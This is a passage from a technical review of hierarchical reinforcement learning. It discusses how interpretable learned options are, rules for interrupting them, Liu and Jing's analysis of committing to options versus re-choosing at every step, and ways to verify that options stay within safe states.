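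Some learned options would be hard to name. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents each option as a point in a continuous space, and the agent picks a new one every ten steps. Similar behaviours end up close together in this space, though the paper measured similarity by distance and did not ask people. Consecutive options were about 30% as far apart as two options picked at random in a large maze, and about 25% in a task with two cubes. The behaviour therefore shifts gradually from one option to the next, which may make movement smoother but gives a person no clear point at which one skill ends and another begins.

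One remedy is to name the options before training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists hierarchical policies as one way to explain an agent, and some of the methods it covers describe each subgoal in ordinary language. A person then knows what each option is meant to do, but someone still has to check that it does it. Because people write the descriptions, these methods don't show that automatic discovery finds concepts people understand.

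None of these experiments gave people a learned set of options and measured whether it helped them predict the agent. A suitable test would stop an agent at random moments and ask people where it will be ten steps later. One group would see the agent's recent moves, and another would also see the name of its current option. A third would see a label of the same length that someone had made up for a flat agent. The third group matters because people may find any label reassuring.

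### Interrupting an option

The simplest way to control an agent with options is to stop the one that is running. Sutton and colleagues already considered this in 1999, as something an agent could do for itself. Suppose the agent has reached state $s$ with option $o$ running. It can compare the value of carrying on, $Q(s,o)$, with the value of choosing again under its usual high-level policy, $V(s)$. The rule is to stop the option whenever

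$$Q(s,o) < V(s)$$

They proved that following this rule never lowers the value of any state, and raises it wherever the agent has a chance of using the rule to switch. Switching once is an improvement by definition, and since the new policy is at least as good everywhere, the same argument applies to every later switch. The proof requires correct values. If the values are estimates, an error may lead the agent to abandon a good option.

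In a separate paper from their study of option-critic, *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) examine how much an agent loses by committing to each option until it ends. They distinguish the loss from committing while the agent acts from the loss from training it to commit, and show both in a small example.

The agent moves around a loop of cells that surrounds an obstacle. The goal is the top left corner, and the start is on the bottom side, four cells from the left corner and one cell from the right corner. The left route takes 12 moves and the right route takes 14. When the agent reaches the bottom left corner, a random event has a 50% chance of carrying it two cells up the left side. At the bottom right corner, a random event has a 50% chance of carrying it to the top right corner. Each move gives a reward of −1. From any cell, the high-level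 policy can choose between two subgoals, each five cells away, and the low-level policy takes the shortest route to the chosen one.

| | Commits to each subgoal | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| High-level policy trained to commit | −12 | −11 |
| High-level policy trained to choose again | −14 | −8 |

The policy trained to commit goes left, with its first subgoal just above the corner. If the random event carries the agent past that cell, a committed agent steps back down to reach it, so it takes 12 moves whether or not the event happens. If the agent instead chooses again at every step, it continues up from where it landed and takes only 10 moves, which makes its average 11.

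The policy trained to choose again goes right. Half the time, its first move takes it to the top right corner, five cells from the goal. Otherwise it moves up one cell, steps back to the starting corner and tries again, until the random event carries it to the top right. These repeats add two moves on average, for a total of 8. The same policy does badly if it has to commit, because its first subgoal is halfway up the right side. An agent carried to the top right corner then has to walk four cells down to the subgoal and back up again, so it always takes 14 moves.

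Liu and Jing prove that the order of these four results holds in every two-level hierarchy, although some of them may be equal. Choosing again at every step also helped trained agents in their experiments, cutting the average number of steps by 6% to 28% in twelve versions of the four-rooms task with random movement. Agents that did so from the beginning of training performed much worse, because exploration benefits from commitment. They therefore recommend committing while exploring and choosing again at every step after training.

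In a hierarchy with more than two levels, choosing again at every step can make things worse. The guarantee against this then requires that each task may directly call anything the task below it may call. Liu and Jing report a counterexample in which this condition fails and choosing again from the top lowers the value of the overall task.

### Does constant re-choosing make an agent harder to follow?

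Liu and Jing did not test this on people, but their example suggests an answer. The committed agent with a reward of −12 names three subgoals. It reaches the first two and meets the goal on the way to the third. An observer who hears the name of a subgoal knows where the agent will be when it next chooses. The agent with a reward of −8 names a new subgoal at every step. While it waits at the bottom right corner, it alternates between a subgoal far up the right side and one far along the bottom, and goes to neither. The only named cell it ever reaches is the goal. The simple explanation is that it is waiting for a lucky jump, but the names of its subgoals don't reveal this.

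But frequent changes are not always confusing. When the agent with a reward of −11 goes up the left side, it also names a new subgoal at every step, but each is five cells ahead, so an observer can easily tell where it is going. Confusion arises when the agent takes only the first step of an option, because the option's name describes the rest of the journey.

Most of the changes may also be unnecessary. In the same example, an agent that kept its first subgoal unless the random event carried it past that cell would also average 11 moves, while naming just three subgoals per journey. Penalising each switch, as the deliberation cost in option-critic does, would push an agent towards this behaviour. The agent couldn't get the full gain to −8 this way, because that depends on stepping back and forth, and every available subgoal is five cells away.

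If an agent is meant to commit to each sub-behaviour so that people can follow it more easily, it should be trained to do so. In the example, imposing commitment after training lowered the agent's score from −8 to −14, whereas an agent trained to commit scored −12. Developers who follow the paper's advice do the reverse, having the agent commit during training and then letting it choose again at every step. It will then behave differently from the agent people studied during training.

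The guarantees cover only switches that the agent makes to gain more reward, not stops made by a person. A person may stop an option because the reward leaves something out, in which case the stop may rightly lower the value that the agent computes. The agent must then choose what to do next, possibly in a state where it has never had to choose. In the example, the committed agents make high-level decisions at only five cells of the loop. If a person stops such an agent anywhere else, its next choice may not be sensible, because it was never trained to choose there. Stopping options at random moments during training would probably help, but would make exploration somewhat less effective.

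### Options that pursue their own reward

An option trained to reach a subgoal can work against the overall task. In the loop, the agent walked four cells away from a goal only five cells ahead because it was correctly following its low-level policy. That policy was trained with a reward of −1 for every move until the agent reached the subgoal, and no reward for being near the real goal.

Liu and Jing trace this to what an option receives when it ends. In the options framework used by option-critic, the total that an option tries to maximise includes the value of the state where it stops:

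$$G_{\text{option}} = \sum_t R(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

In a typical goal-conditioned hierarchy, the option collects its own reward $R_g$ and the final term is zero:

$$G_{\text{subgoal}} = \sum_t R_g(s_t,a_t)$$

In the first case, training reinforces the option when it helps the overall task, while in the second, the option's training does not depend on the high-level policy's objective.

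Committing to a subgoal can make an agent fail much more often when something unexpected happens. Liu and Jing tested an existing goal-conditioned method on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach targets. With random disturbances, agents that committed to their subgoals succeeded in 49.1% of attempts, and letting the high-level policy set a new subgoal at every step raised this to 72.1%. Without the disturbances, the rates were 91.7% and 94.0%. Each comparison used the same policies, so the difference came from how long the agent kept pursuing a subgoal that was no longer useful.

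These failures make the agent less efficient, but it recovers once the option ends. An option could do more harm if its own reward left out something that the task penalises. Suppose a robot has an option for reaching a doorway, trained with a reward of −1 per step. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses a puddle, which the overall task penalises by 10, while the way round takes 8 steps. The option goes through the puddle, so the robot's total reward is −16 instead of −8. The high-level policy can learn not to use the option, but it can't make the option go round the puddle, so it has to use another option or primitive actions.

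Training every option on the overall reward would avoid this conflict, but it would probably make the options harder to understand. The name "reach the doorway" describes an option trained on that subgoal quite well. An option trained on overall reward goes wherever the reward is, and its behaviour may be hard to put into words. A compromise is to keep the option's subgoal and add the task's penalties to its reward. The name then still describes where the option goes, and the option is penalised for crossing the puddle.

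### Removing and restricting options

Removing an option that a person dislikes does not prevent the behaviour if the agent keeps all its primitive actions. The planner still finds the same best behaviour, only more slowly. A robot that loses its option for cutting through a laboratory will still go through the laboratory, one step at a time, if that is the best route.

Removing an option can have more effect on an agent that is still learning. Some agents succeeded at long tasks only when they could choose among options lasting several steps, so removing an option might keep an agent from finding a certain behaviour. This isn't guaranteed, because it would depend on how long the agent trained and how well it explored. Removal is more reliable when the agent has no primitive actions, but the remaining options may still pass through the same states. To check, someone would have to list every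 state the remaining options can visit.

To forbid a behaviour, a designer has to restrict the actions themselves, for instance by blocking every move into the laboratory in both the options and the primitive actions. The standard model of an option can't show whether the option breaks such a rule, because it leaves out the states along the way. If two options earn the same reward and reach the same door in the same number of steps, their models are identical, even if one goes through the laboratory and the other goes around it. The planner also needs to know, for each option and starting state, the probability that the option enters a forbidden state before it stops.

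With these numbers, it becomes possible to check options separately and combine the results. Suppose option $i$ enters a forbidden state with probability at most $p_i$, from any state in its start set. For a sequence of $n$ options chosen in advance, the probability of at least one violation is then at most

$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

If each option has at most a 0.1% probability of causing a given event, a sequence of 50 options has at most a 5% probability of causing it. This holds however the high-level policy chooses the options, because the 0.1% limit applies in every state where an option may start. The result follows from ordinary probability theory and the definition of an option, but it depends on several conditions that are easy to miss.

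Every option has to start in a state that the check covered. If an option for crossing a room was tested only from the east door, the result doesn't apply when the agent enters from the west. Each option must therefore end where another can safely start, and any primitive actions the agent takes between options need their own check. Testing options separately also doesn't ensure that a whole plan stays within a limit on a total, such as battery use. If four options each use at most 30% of the battery, a plan that calls all four may need 120%. The planner can handle this if the state includes the remaining charge, though the options then have more states to cover.

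Interruptions undermine this kind of check. Testing complete runs shows what happens when an option starts in an approved state and runs until it stops. If the agent switches options halfway through a run, the next option may start in a state that nobody tested. An agent that chooses again at every step may never complete an option.

A stricter property holds under any pattern of switching between options. Suppose that, within some set of safe states, no option takes an action that can lead outside the set. An agent that starts in the set then stays there, whichever option it uses at each step and whenever a person interrupts it, provided its primitive actions obey the same rule. In a task with a list of states and known transitions, a computer can check this by examining each action that each option might take in each safe state. The work grows in proportion to the number of options, so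 checking twice as many options as necessary takes about twice as long.
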